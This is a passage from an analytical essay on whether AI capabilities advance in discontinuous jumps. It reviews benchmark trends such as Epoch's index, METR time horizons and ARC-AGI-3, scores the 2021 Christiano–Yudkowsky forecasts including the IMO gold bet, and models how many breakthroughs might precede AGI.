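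Epoch dates the change of slope to 8 April 2024, five months before any reasoning model came out. The rate rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The date may be early partly because Epoch required the two lines to meet. Such a fit can't show a sudden step, so the line has to turn upwards early to reach the higher scores. Epoch's 90% interval for the date is also wide, from March 2023 to August 2024. The evidence that progress sped up is stronger. When Epoch repeatedly resampled the data, the bent line scored better than a straight one 90% of the time on one standard criterion and about 80% of the time on a stricter one.

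A later study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), did allow for a jump. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well they predicted the rest. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of separate lines, with a one-off jump between them and progress two to three times faster afterward. But some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data can't rule out a gradual change. Epoch had already warned that real accelerations might be more continuous than a single-break method assumes.

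The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to write a working program without outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so this is weak evidence that progress was steady. However, the three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

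### METR's time horizons

To measure progress, METR records how long software tasks take skilled people, gives the same tasks to an AI, and fits a curve to show how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The table compares METR's original figures, as Epoch lists them, with scores on Epoch's index.

| Model | Release | Epoch index | 50% time horizon |
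|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 19 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 | 22 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 39 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 4 hours 49 minutes |

METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. At that rate, the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview would take less than two months, but it took nearly three. So o1-preview, the first reasoning model, was a jump on Epoch's index but not on METR's measure, where growth sped up only afterwards. The reverse happened with Claude Opus 4.5, which matched GPT-5 on Epoch's index but had twice its time horizon.

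A ten-year jump would be about 17 doublings, which would have taken the horizon from 19 minutes to more than twenty years of full-time work. Progress during 2025 was much more gradual. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) points out that the longest horizon grew about fourfold in a year through advances that were each fairly small.

METR's measure also depends heavily on which tasks it includes. Its January 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214, while GPT-4's fell from 5.4 to 3.5. Neither model had changed, but the measured growth between them went from about 26-fold to 61-fold, and the implied doubling time fell from 6.2 months to 4.9. In March, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the figures for recent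 AI models by up to 20%.

The required success rate also matters. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a time horizon of almost five hours at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models. According to a footnote in *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the new version, the 80% record nearly stagnated after GPT-4, improved rapidly while companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after o3. On that reading, reasoning models raised the trend line more than they steepened it.

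METR's tasks are now too easy to show whether progress is still coming in jumps. By April 2026 the longest measured horizon was about 17 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, METR can't tell how long a task would have to be for the model's chance of success to fall to one half. A model with a horizon of 17 hours could score about the same as one with a horizon of several weeks.

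### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, reached this ceiling. Anthropic said it could find flaws in software by itself. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos exceeded the earlier trend on cyber tasks. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, replied that it was close to the trend on Epoch's index. Both can be right, since a model can be far ahead of the trend at hacking and only slightly ahead on average.

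Anthropic fitted its own line to the scores of eight of its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, on a version of Epoch's index and found a rise of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later the same month, scored only one point above the line.

Some of those five months may reflect Anthropic catching up with other companies. Anthropic's line includes only its own models. On Epoch's index, Claude Opus 4.6 was about two points below the trend for all companies. Claude Fable 5, a public model from the same family as Mythos, came out in June and was only half a point above that trend.

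There are also signs of a jump outside the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. But software contains many old, undiscovered flaws. A somewhat better tool could find years' worth of them in a few months, so the number of discoveries can jump much more than the tool's ability.

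It isn't clear what made Mythos better. Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain Mythos. The improvement may instead have come from a larger training run. If so, Mythos would resemble GPT-3, a jump that came mostly from spending.

### Anthropic's models after Mythos

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported on 5 November that the company's models after Mythos had not returned to the old rate of improvement, as they should have if Mythos was only a one-time jump. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute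 was not the cause. It guessed that about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 came from using AI in research.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says he thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. He says somebody looking only at public models could still argue for that pattern.

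Globaia gives METR's rates as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 since. As a rough check, a year at the old rate plus a single step of about 6 points comes to 21 points. The low end of METR's interval is a little over 22, so a change of slope fits the data better than a single step, but not by a wide margin.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes several other reasons METR gave for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. When METR added other companies' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. That could be the better figure if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and has since caught up. Overall, METR estimated that the pace of progress had about doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times.

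Anthropic's public position is more guarded. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much, and he promised a report with its analysis (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). A few days later, the company released Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for AI that accelerates research. Mowshowitz disputes this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2021 debate and now works at METR, also thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold.

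The public version of that model, Claude Fable 5.2, set a new record of 174 on Epoch's index, according to Globaia. Epoch's September trend line would have reached about 168 by then, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of that trend. But Epoch had recalculated the index in between, so it is safer to compare Fable 5.2 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose scores are fixed. The record rose 17.7 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, and 19 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2. By this comparison, progress across all companies has been fast since 2024 but has sped up only slightly since GPT-5.

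### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The most dramatic rise in scores in 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March, the best model scored 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

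The foundation also reported 99.9% for Astra on the same day, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The difference came from the harness, the program that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. The 62.7% came from the standard harness that the foundation uses for every company's models, and the 99.9% came from one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The gap between 0.5% and 99.9% therefore reflects improvements in both the model and the harness.

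Even the rise to 62.7% is hard to convert into years, because the scores started close to zero. Suppose models had taken a year to get from zero to 0.5%. If scores had kept rising at that constant rate, Astra would be more than 120 years early. But if they had doubled every month from 0.5%, they would have reached 62.7% after seven months, and Astra would be only a month or two early.

Progress is easier to compare using odds, the ratio of success to failure, because each percentage point is harder to gain near zero and near 100%. The odds were about 1 to 199 in March, 1 to 2.3 in July, and 1.7 to 1 in September. They tripled each month from March to July, then grew about 2.7 times a month until Astra. On this scale, Astra continued the earlier improvement, though two intervals are a very short trend.

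Astra was also near the trend on Epoch's index. It scored 167, about six weeks ahead of the trend line, which was at 165.3 for that date. No model had set a record since June, and the best score had fallen below the line, so part of Astra's gain was catching up to the trend.

### Whether averages hide jumps

An index can miss a jump because it combines many tests. If it gave 40 benchmarks equal weight, a model that made ten years' worth of progress on one and none on the others would be only three months ahead on the index. Epoch's method is more complicated than an average, but it still describes each model with a single number, so a narrow leap has only a small effect.

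Claude Fable 5.2 shows how uneven progress can be. It scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic says the model improved even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. But on a test of operating a computer it scored 89.3%, only two points more than Claude Opus 5.5, according to Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*. Hacking is more worrying, because an AI could be dangerous through that one ability even if its average performance stayed on trend.

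A leap on one benchmark doesn't prove that the underlying ability jumped, though. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult math problems, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% about half a year later. Under the formula behind the index, a score climbs slowly while a test is far too hard, quickly when the model's ability approaches the test's difficulty, and slowly again near the top. Even if ability rises steadily, the quick part will look like a jump when the problems are all about equally hard.

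The forum post *General capability* argues that no measure of general ability has a natural scale. It compares Epoch's index to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 may not reflect the same difference in intelligence as the gap between 115 and 130. A different formula could stretch one part of the index and shrink another, which would change the size of every jump. This is a good reason not to rely on exact figures, but it matters less for the ten-year threshold, because the steps since 2023 would have to be several times larger to reach it.

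### Whether one idea produced any of the steps

Reasoning models come closest to a jump from one idea. Comparing DeepSeek's two models suggests that adding reasoning was worth about a year of progress. That is similar to the transformer's one-year lead in translation and somewhat less than the nearly two years Epoch estimates the transformer was worth for language models. These estimates use different measures, so the comparison is loose, but if the transformer counts as a jump, reasoning probably should too.

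Christiano's side can reply that reasoning models came from several changes at once. Epoch says that companies began using more reinforcement learning, more compute for each answer and long written reasoning within the same few months, and it can't separate their effects. Researchers had used reinforcement learning for years and had been prompting models to write out their steps since at least 2022. But the transformer also combined existing ideas, so by the same argument it was less of a single invention too.

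Outsiders don't know enough to say what drove the jumps of 2026. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, including its analysis of what might slow progress down. McCandlish said that revealing what was driving the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster.

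## How the predictions of 2021 came out

Outsiders may not know what drove the progress of 2026, but they can compare it with what Christiano and Yudkowsky predicted in the autumn of 2021. They named several events that would be evidence for one view or the other. Only one became a bet with a probability from each man and a deadline that has now passed.

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students. They get six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours each, and about 8% of them win gold.

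In November 2021, Yudkowsky asked Christiano what AI should not be able to prove within five years. Christiano said he would forecast by extrapolating from the results of existing theorem provers, programs that write proofs in a formal language a computer can check. He thought a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was significantly more than five years away. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised at all by shocking headlines about theorem proving in 2023 and a gold in 2024. Christiano put the chance of a gold in 2024 at about 1%, which he soon raised to 2%, and the chance of one by the end of 2025 below 4%. Metaculus forecasters put the chance by the end of 2025 at 8%, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky doubled their 8% to at least 16%.

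Christiano then read ten years of Olympiad problems and felt bad about his 4% forecast for gold. He had underestimated how often four solved problems are enough for gold. He thought a very impressive prover had some chance of gold in six of the ten years, although it would be tough in four of those six. He raised his forecast for gold to 8% and kept 4% for solving the hardest problem.

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the final terms in February. The forecasts were 8% and 16% that an AI built before the contest would win gold under the contest's time limits in at least one IMO from 2022 to 2025. Silver and bronze didn't count, though Christiano thought them much more likely. Unlike the official challenge, the bet didn't require the company to release its AI to the public.

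### The gold medals of July 2025

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. Even a gold score would not have met the terms, because people first translated the problems into formal language and, as Willison (2025) recounts, the systems took up to three days on some of them.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both achieved gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems. OpenAI announced its result right after the closing ceremony, and Google DeepMind waited until the following Monday, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). Both used experimental language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the time limits and without tools or internet access. Both solved the same five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, just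 enough for gold.

Google DeepMind's result was graded more reliably than OpenAI's. IT-Online (2025) reports that the Olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs by the criteria they use for students. OpenAI had former medallists mark its proofs. Both companies published their solutions, so other mathematicians could check them.

Christiano had told traders on the forecasting site Manifold that he would concede to Yudkowsky if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had won gold at the 2025 contest. According to a commenter on his post, he later confirmed the result. Yudkowsky had won, and Manifold's question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* resolved to yes.

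Christiano's other forecast held up, though narrowly. In 2025 no AI solved problem 6, the hardest by his definition. In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five students managed, but his definition counted problem 3 as the hardest whenever problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, and AlphaProof failed problem 3. Yudkowsky had not given a probability for this event, so the result doesn't help compare the two men's forecasts.

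### How much one bet can settle

We score a bet by dividing the probability one forecaster gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other gave it. In the first exchange, Yudkowsky gave an AI gold a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 4%, so the result is four to one in Yudkowsky's favour. On the final terms, Christiano's figure was 8%, which reduces the ratio to two to one. If no AI had won gold, the ratio on those terms would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, or about 1.1 to one. Someone who had trusted both men equally would now give Yudkowsky's view a probability of 67% based on the final terms, or 80% based on the first exchange.

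Even the smaller of those changes is probably too large. One commenter on the bet said he would shift his trust by only about 5%, because neither man seemed to have spent much effort on the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. He had never worked in theorem proving, and people want to compare two theories of AI progress, not a few hours of thought by each man. Another commenter believed that most deep learning researchers would have given a probability even higher than 16%. If so, the gold may show that Christiano misjudged one field but provide little evidence about whether AI advances in jumps.

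Christiano also proposed a side bet, which the two never settled. He gave an AI about a 20% chance of solving all six problems if it won gold, and he guessed that Yudkowsky would say at least 50%, since an AI might jump straight past the human level. The AIs that won gold solved five. If Christiano guessed right about Yudkowsky's number, this result favours Christiano by at least 80 to 50, or 1.6 to one, and cancels most of what he lost on the main bet.

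In the 2021 exchange, Christiano gave an example of how slowly evidence from predictions builds up. Suppose he gives each of eight independent, surprising events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gives each a 12% chance. If none happens, the evidence favours Christiano by (0.96 ÷ 0.88)⁸, or about two to one. If exactly one happens, it favours Yudkowsky by 3 × (0.88 ÷ 0.96)⁷, or about 1.6 to one.

| Events that happen | Chance if 4% is right | Chance if 12% is right | Result favours |
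|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 36% | Christiano, 2.0 to 1 |
| One | 24% | 39% | Yudkowsky, 1.6 to 1 |
| Two | 4% | 19% | Yudkowsky, 5.3 to 1 |

Even if Yudkowsky's numbers are exactly right, there is a 36% chance that nothing happens and the evidence favors Christiano. The two made only one bet of this kind. To reach odds of 20 to 1, we would need about 54 on average if Yudkowsky is right and about 76 if Christiano is.

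### A surprise without a discontinuity

The gold medals surprised people who had made forecasts in 2021. They came 14 years before the Metaculus median, and even Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's model, had thought gold in 2025 was very unlikely, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

But AI was already close to gold by July 2025, so the medals were no clear break from the recent trend. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The models solved five problems, rated between 5 and 25. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, and in May Google had announced that its Deep Think model had solved one rated 30 from the US national contest. The sixth problem was rated 50, which Chen calls "brutal", and the models didn't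 find the right answer.

Models already on sale also did fairly well. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem rated 25 and earned a good deal of partial credit on two others, although it had to generate many attempts and pick the best. The new models had one submission each and left no logical gaps in five proofs. Epoch AI considers this a real gain in reliability.

The easy problems don't make the medal a fluke, because the Olympiad sets its cutoff after marking and the cutoff is higher in an easy year. In 2025, a contestant needed to solve all five of the easier problems. But no problem had a difficulty rating between 25 and 50, so the contest could not show how far the models had advanced. Epoch AI says that failing the sixth problem rules out only extremely rapid progress. The contest therefore gives no sign of a jump and only weak evidence against one.

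Judging by medals also turns gradual improvement into a yes-or-no result. A score of 28 in 2024 left the bet open, and a score of 35 a year later, a difference of one problem, settled it in Yudkowsky's favor. People who followed the field closely were much less surprised than the forecasters of 2021. Manifold traders gave gold an 82% chance in May and a 45% chance three days before the contest.

The method was less expected than the date. Christiano had planned to extrapolate from formal theorem provers, and in 2024 at least one Manifold trader expected the winning system to be more than a language model. But OpenAI said it had used only general-purpose techniques. Someone who followed only the provers would have missed the source of much of the progress. This fits Yudkowsky's warning that people may not know beforehand which trend to watch.

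Yudkowsky had also doubted that anyone can reliably say what AI will not do more than about two years ahead. He recalled asking a group of prominent AI researchers for the least impressive thing that definitely couldn't be done within two years. Only one answered, naming a test of language understanding called Winograd schemas, and AI passed it the year after the two years were up. Christiano replied that how far ahead one can predict depends on how long and robust the trend is, and that theorem proving had hardly any trend. Christiano's confident "no" at four years was wrong, which supports Yudkowsky's doubt.

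The medals give Christiano some support on a different point. Several groups reached the same level at almost the same time by different routes, so no single idea can have given one of them a large lead. A team of three at OpenAI produced its result in a two-month sprint, but the team built on a large company's models, and Google DeepMind matched the result within days. Harmonic, a company whose AI writes formal proofs, solved the same five problems.

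Christiano had written that if an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He would change his mind somewhat less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems, and it could not. He also wrote, three years before he lost, that he would learn little from a gold about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving.

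### The Riemann hypothesis and world growth

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Yudkowsky suggested that if a machine proved it well before AI had sped up the world economy, that would fit his view of AI progress better than Christiano's. Christiano gave a one in three chance that a machine would prove it before world output grew by a sustained 7% a year.

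Nobody has proved the hypothesis, and the world economy still grows at about 3% a year, so this prediction is still unresolved.

The prediction would be hard to score even after a proof. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 65% if AGI was still a long way off and 40% if it was about five years away. Those were not chances of a proof before fast growth, so we can't divide one man's number by the other's. He was also reluctant to use the 7% threshold, because growth might reach it for reasons unrelated to AI. A day later Christiano said that a proof would not surprise him much, since 7% growth would come fairly late and leave plenty of time for one. A machine proof tomorrow would favour Yudkowsky only modestly.

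In the comments on the Olympiad bet, Christiano gave at least a 25% chance that automation would make the economy grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Yudkowsky expects the world to end before anything like that happens. Growth is much closer to their main disagreement than mathematics is, but Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win a bet on it before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

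### Fifty billion dollars for one model

Yudkowsky named spending of more than $50 billion on a single model as one of the signs that would favour Christiano. No company has announced spending that much on one model. Technology companies spend far more than that on data centres, but they use the same buildings to train many models and to serve customers, and they don't publish how much they spend on each, so the sign can't be scored as Yudkowsky worded it. The growth in spending somewhat favours Christiano, who predicted "truly massive training runs" in the not that distant future.

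Such spending should not earn Christiano much credit, though, because Yudkowsky never said it would not happen, only that Christiano's view predicted it more narrowly. Christiano also did not accept all the signs Yudkowsky chose for him. He didn't expect anyone to spend $10 trillion on a model until people had already faced the danger from AI, and he didn't expect many programmers to earn $10 million a year.

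### A tenfold saving on a crowded task

Christiano's clearest test of his view was whether DeepMind would match Google Brain's translation results the following year with a tenth of the compute. He would have been surprised if it had. DeepMind announced no such result before Google merged the two groups in April 2023, so the test ended in his favour, but one year without a surprise is weak evidence for his view.

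He held the general version more firmly. The world would be very far from the one he expected if teams of 10 to 20 people were making hundredfold improvements on the best existing methods as transformative AI approached. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would publish the data needed to check this for expensive models, and he was largely right, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose how much compute they use to train their leading models.

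The best-known candidate is DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, when language modelling was already a crowded field. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, over 11 times as many, but V3 beat it on most of the tests DeepSeek reported.

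This is weaker evidence against Christiano than it looks. Much of the saving came from a mixture-of-experts design, which Google researchers had used for translation in 2017 and Meta had chosen not to use. V3 also combined many smaller improvements. Christiano's test compares a new idea with its best rivals at the time, and the rivals most likely to have been efficient published nothing. The marker is unresolved. No one has confirmed a case in which one new idea gave a small team a tenfold lead over the whole field.

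### Looser forecasts

Around the same time, Yudkowsky guessed very tentatively that AGI would kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised. Waymo now sells rides in driverless cars in several American cities, so on an ordinary reading he was wrong. A commenter proposed a stricter test, which requires a car that the public can use and that drives itself across the United States from coast to coast. On that reading, the guess may still be open. The miss counts against his expectation that regulators would hold such products back for a long time, but not against his view of breakthroughs.

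Christiano predicted in 2021 that for the next ten years, developers would train powerful AI mostly by having it imitate human behaviour, then adjust it with much smaller amounts of feedback on longer tasks. This described DeepSeek's R1 well in early 2025, if adding reasoning took as little extra compute as Epoch AI estimates. Companies have since used more reinforcement learning, and the forecast runs until 2031. Christiano contrasted this kind of training with "theorem-proving working well". He was too pessimistic about theorem-proving, because the same language models learned to do it.

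## What a series of jumps means for forecasts

We learn little from the 2021 predictions about how often jumps will come from now on. We can still estimate, if jumps kept coming, how long the next one should take, whether AGI is likely to arrive first, and how many warnings people would get. The probabilities below come from simple models and depend on their assumptions, some of which are poor.

### Waiting for the next transformer

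In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander uses Lindy's law to estimate how long people will take to find a paradigm as revolutionary as the transformer. Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer came out nine years ago, so he expects the search to take nine more years, with a 25% chance that it takes three years or less.

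Both numbers come from one formula. If an event hasn't happened for T years, the chance that it happens within the next t years is t ÷ (t + T). With T = 9, the chance is 9 ÷ 18, or 50%, within nine years and 3 ÷ 12, or 25%, within three.

The reasoning is that we are probably not at a special point in the gap between two breakthroughs, so there is a one in four chance that we are in its last quarter. If we are, the nine years since the last breakthrough make up at least three quarters of the gap, and at most three years remain.

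Alexander uses the same rule in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* to estimate how long AI's present trend will last. He dates the era of scaling from 2019, seven years ago, and gets a 2 ÷ (2 + 7) = 22% chance that the trend will end within two years. He means this as a default for people who claim to know nothing about what drives the trend.

The answer depends heavily on which breakthrough the count starts from. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes deep learning in 2010 and reasoning models in 2024. If reasoning models were as big an advance as the transformer, the wait is much shorter.

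| Last breakthrough | Years since | 25% chance of the next within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years |
| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Reasoning models | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |

The forecast also depends on whether "about as long again" refers to the median or the average wait. In Alexander's formula, nine years is the median. The average is infinite because the formula allows for extremely long waits, including a 10% chance of more than 81 years. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from other civilisations might last, states the law in terms of the average. If the average remaining wait is nine years, the chance of a breakthrough within t years becomes 1 − (9 ÷ (9 + t))². The median wait is then 3.7 years, and the chance of a breakthrough reaches 25% after 1.4 years.

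### When the waiting rule fails

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used this kind of reasoning when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969. He gave a 50% chance that the Wall, then eight years old, would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down twenty years later.

The physicist Carlton Caves criticized Gott's rule in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000). In one of his examples, the rule gives a woman celebrating her 50th birthday a one in three chance of living past 150. In another, a prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes, and sees that it has run for 20. He has exactly ten minutes left, but the rule gives only a two in three chance that he has at least ten.

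Caves traces the error to missing information about how common gaps of different lengths are. Once we know that nine years have passed, we can rule out shorter gaps, but we still need to know how often ten-year gaps occur compared with fifty-year ones. Gott's formula is correct only if a gap of 20 years is a quarter as likely as one of 10, a gap of 40 years a quarter as likely as one of 20, and so on. This assumption is reasonable only for someone who has no idea what time scale is involved.

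Alexander says that fields tend to attract more researchers as easy discoveries run out, and that this usually keeps the time between advances about constant. If the average gap is nine years and a breakthrough is equally likely in any year, the chance of one within t years is 1 − e^(−t/9). This reaches 25% after 2.6 years and 50% after 6.2, somewhat sooner than under Lindy's law.

The two models' predictions differ more the longer we go without a breakthrough. Under Lindy's law, the chance of one in the next year is 10% now but would fall to about 3% after 20 more years without one. At a constant rate, it would stay near 10%. Alexander thinks a breakthrough will come sooner than either model predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly and AI will soon contribute to the research. He treats Lindy's law as an upper limit on the wait. Christiano would agree that the number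 of researchers has grown but expect each advance to be smaller, in which case the wait for one as big as the transformer could get longer.

### Whether a jump or AGI comes first

To estimate the chance that another jump will come before AGI, we also need a rate for AGI. Suppose jumps come at a constant rate of a per year and AGI comes independently at a constant rate of b per year. In any short period, the chance of a jump is proportional to a and the chance of AGI to b, so the chance that a jump comes first is a ÷ (a + b).

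One jump every nine years means a = 0.111. We turn a median for AGI into a rate by dividing 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) by the number of years. A median of five years gives b = 0.139, and the chance that a jump comes first is 0.111 ÷ 0.250, or 44%. Because the rates stay the same after each jump, the chance of at least two is 44% of 44%, or about 20%.

| Median wait for AGI | At least one jump first | At least two jumps first | Average number of jumps |
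|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 44% | 20% | 0.8 |
| 10 years | 62% | 38% | 1.6 |
| 20 years | 76% | 58% | 3.2 |

In this model, people who expect AGI soon should usually expect fewer jumps before it, even if they agree with everyone else about how often jumps happen.

A constant rate for AGI is hard to believe. With a median of five years, it implies a 13% chance that AGI arrives in the next year and a 12.5% chance that it takes more than fifteen. Most forecasters would put more of the probability near the median. If AGI were certain to arrive in exactly five years, the chance of a jump first would be 43%, almost the same as with a constant AGI rate. For exactly twenty years, it would be 89% instead of 76%. With the same fixed dates but Lindy's law for the jumps, the chances are 36% and 69%. The choice of assumptions therefore matters little over five years but a good deal over twenty.

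The definition of a jump matters more, since changing it alone can move the forecast from 76% to about 3%. The model's 76% is for an advance like the transformer, which put language models about two years ahead by Epoch's estimate. For jumps worth a century of earlier progress, AI Impacts found a rate of about 0.1% a year in a typical technology. That rate and a 20-year median for AGI give about a 3% chance that such a jump comes first.

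The rate for AGI is also very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes a way to estimate it without first choosing a median. The method treats each year as an attempt to build AGI, with the same unknown chance of success, and lowers the estimate of that chance after every failure. In the simplest version, known as Laplace's rule, the chance of success after n failures is 1 ÷ (n + 2). Counting from 1956, when AI became a field, there had been 70 failures by the end of 2025, which gives a 1.4% chance for 2026. Counting from AlexNet's win in 2012 gives about 6%. Epoch AI also describes a more general version, in which forecasters choose the chance for the first year and how quickly failures should lower it. None of these versions takes into account what current models can do, so they are better as a starting point than as a forecast.

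### If a jump brings AGI nearer

The model's weakest assumption is that jumps and the arrival of AGI are independent. A jump could raise the chance of AGI in the following years, or it could be the step that produces AGI.

Suppose one jump in four takes AI straight to AGI. People can learn from only the other three, which come once every twelve years on average. If the median for AGI is still five years, the chance of such a jump before AGI falls from 44% to 38%.

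Now suppose no jump is AGI itself, but the first one triples the rate at which AGI arrives. To keep the overall median at five years, we have to lower the pre-jump rate from 14% a year to about 10%. The chance that a jump comes before AGI then rises to 52%, but the median time from that jump to AGI is only 2.3 years instead of five. With an overall median of 20 years, the chance of a jump first rises from 76% to 87%, and the median time from the jump to AGI falls from 20 years to 14. Warnings are therefore more likely in this version of the model, but less useful because they leave less time.

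There are good reasons to expect faster progress after a jump. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) describes two earlier forecasting models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE, in which AI takes over part of AI research and this shortens the time to AGI. In these models, a jump in AI's research ability would speed up all later progress. This is consistent with the link AI Impacts noticed between jumps and faster progress afterwards.

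A jump could also delay AGI by frightening governments into restricting research. The model doesn't include this effect, although such a delay is one of the main things a warning could achieve.

### If AGI needs a fixed number of insights

The models above allow AGI to arrive at any time, with or without a jump. Some people think AGI needs a certain number of further ideas. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* describes a forecasting model of this kind. The model assumes that progress depends on accumulating insights, meaning fundamental advances in understanding that improve AI without using more resources. It treats computing power separately, as an expensive and limited resource that won't be enough by itself.

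If AGI needs k more insights, the last one produces AGI, so at most k − 1 can serve as warnings. The table assumes that researchers find the insights one after another at a constant rate, with each taking nine years on average.

| Insights still needed | Most warnings possible | Median wait for AGI | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 years | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 15 years | 31% |
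| 3 | 2 | 24 years | 10% |
| 4 | 3 | 33 years | 3% |

Tyre worries most about the case in the first row. Even if two insights are missing, AGI could come soon after the warning. The median gap is about six years, but there is a 10% chance that the gap is less than one year.

The waits in the table are probably too long, because researchers don't have to find insights in order. If different groups search for all of them at once, and each insight still takes nine years on average, the median wait for two insights falls from 15 years to 11, and the median wait for four falls from 33 years to about 17.

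"At most" also matters because people may not recognise an insight when it appears. Researchers used attention in translation for about three years before the transformer, and few outsiders saw it as a step towards AGI. If several insights work only in combination, as Yudkowsky believed those behind the Wright Flyer did, the early ones may have no visible effect.

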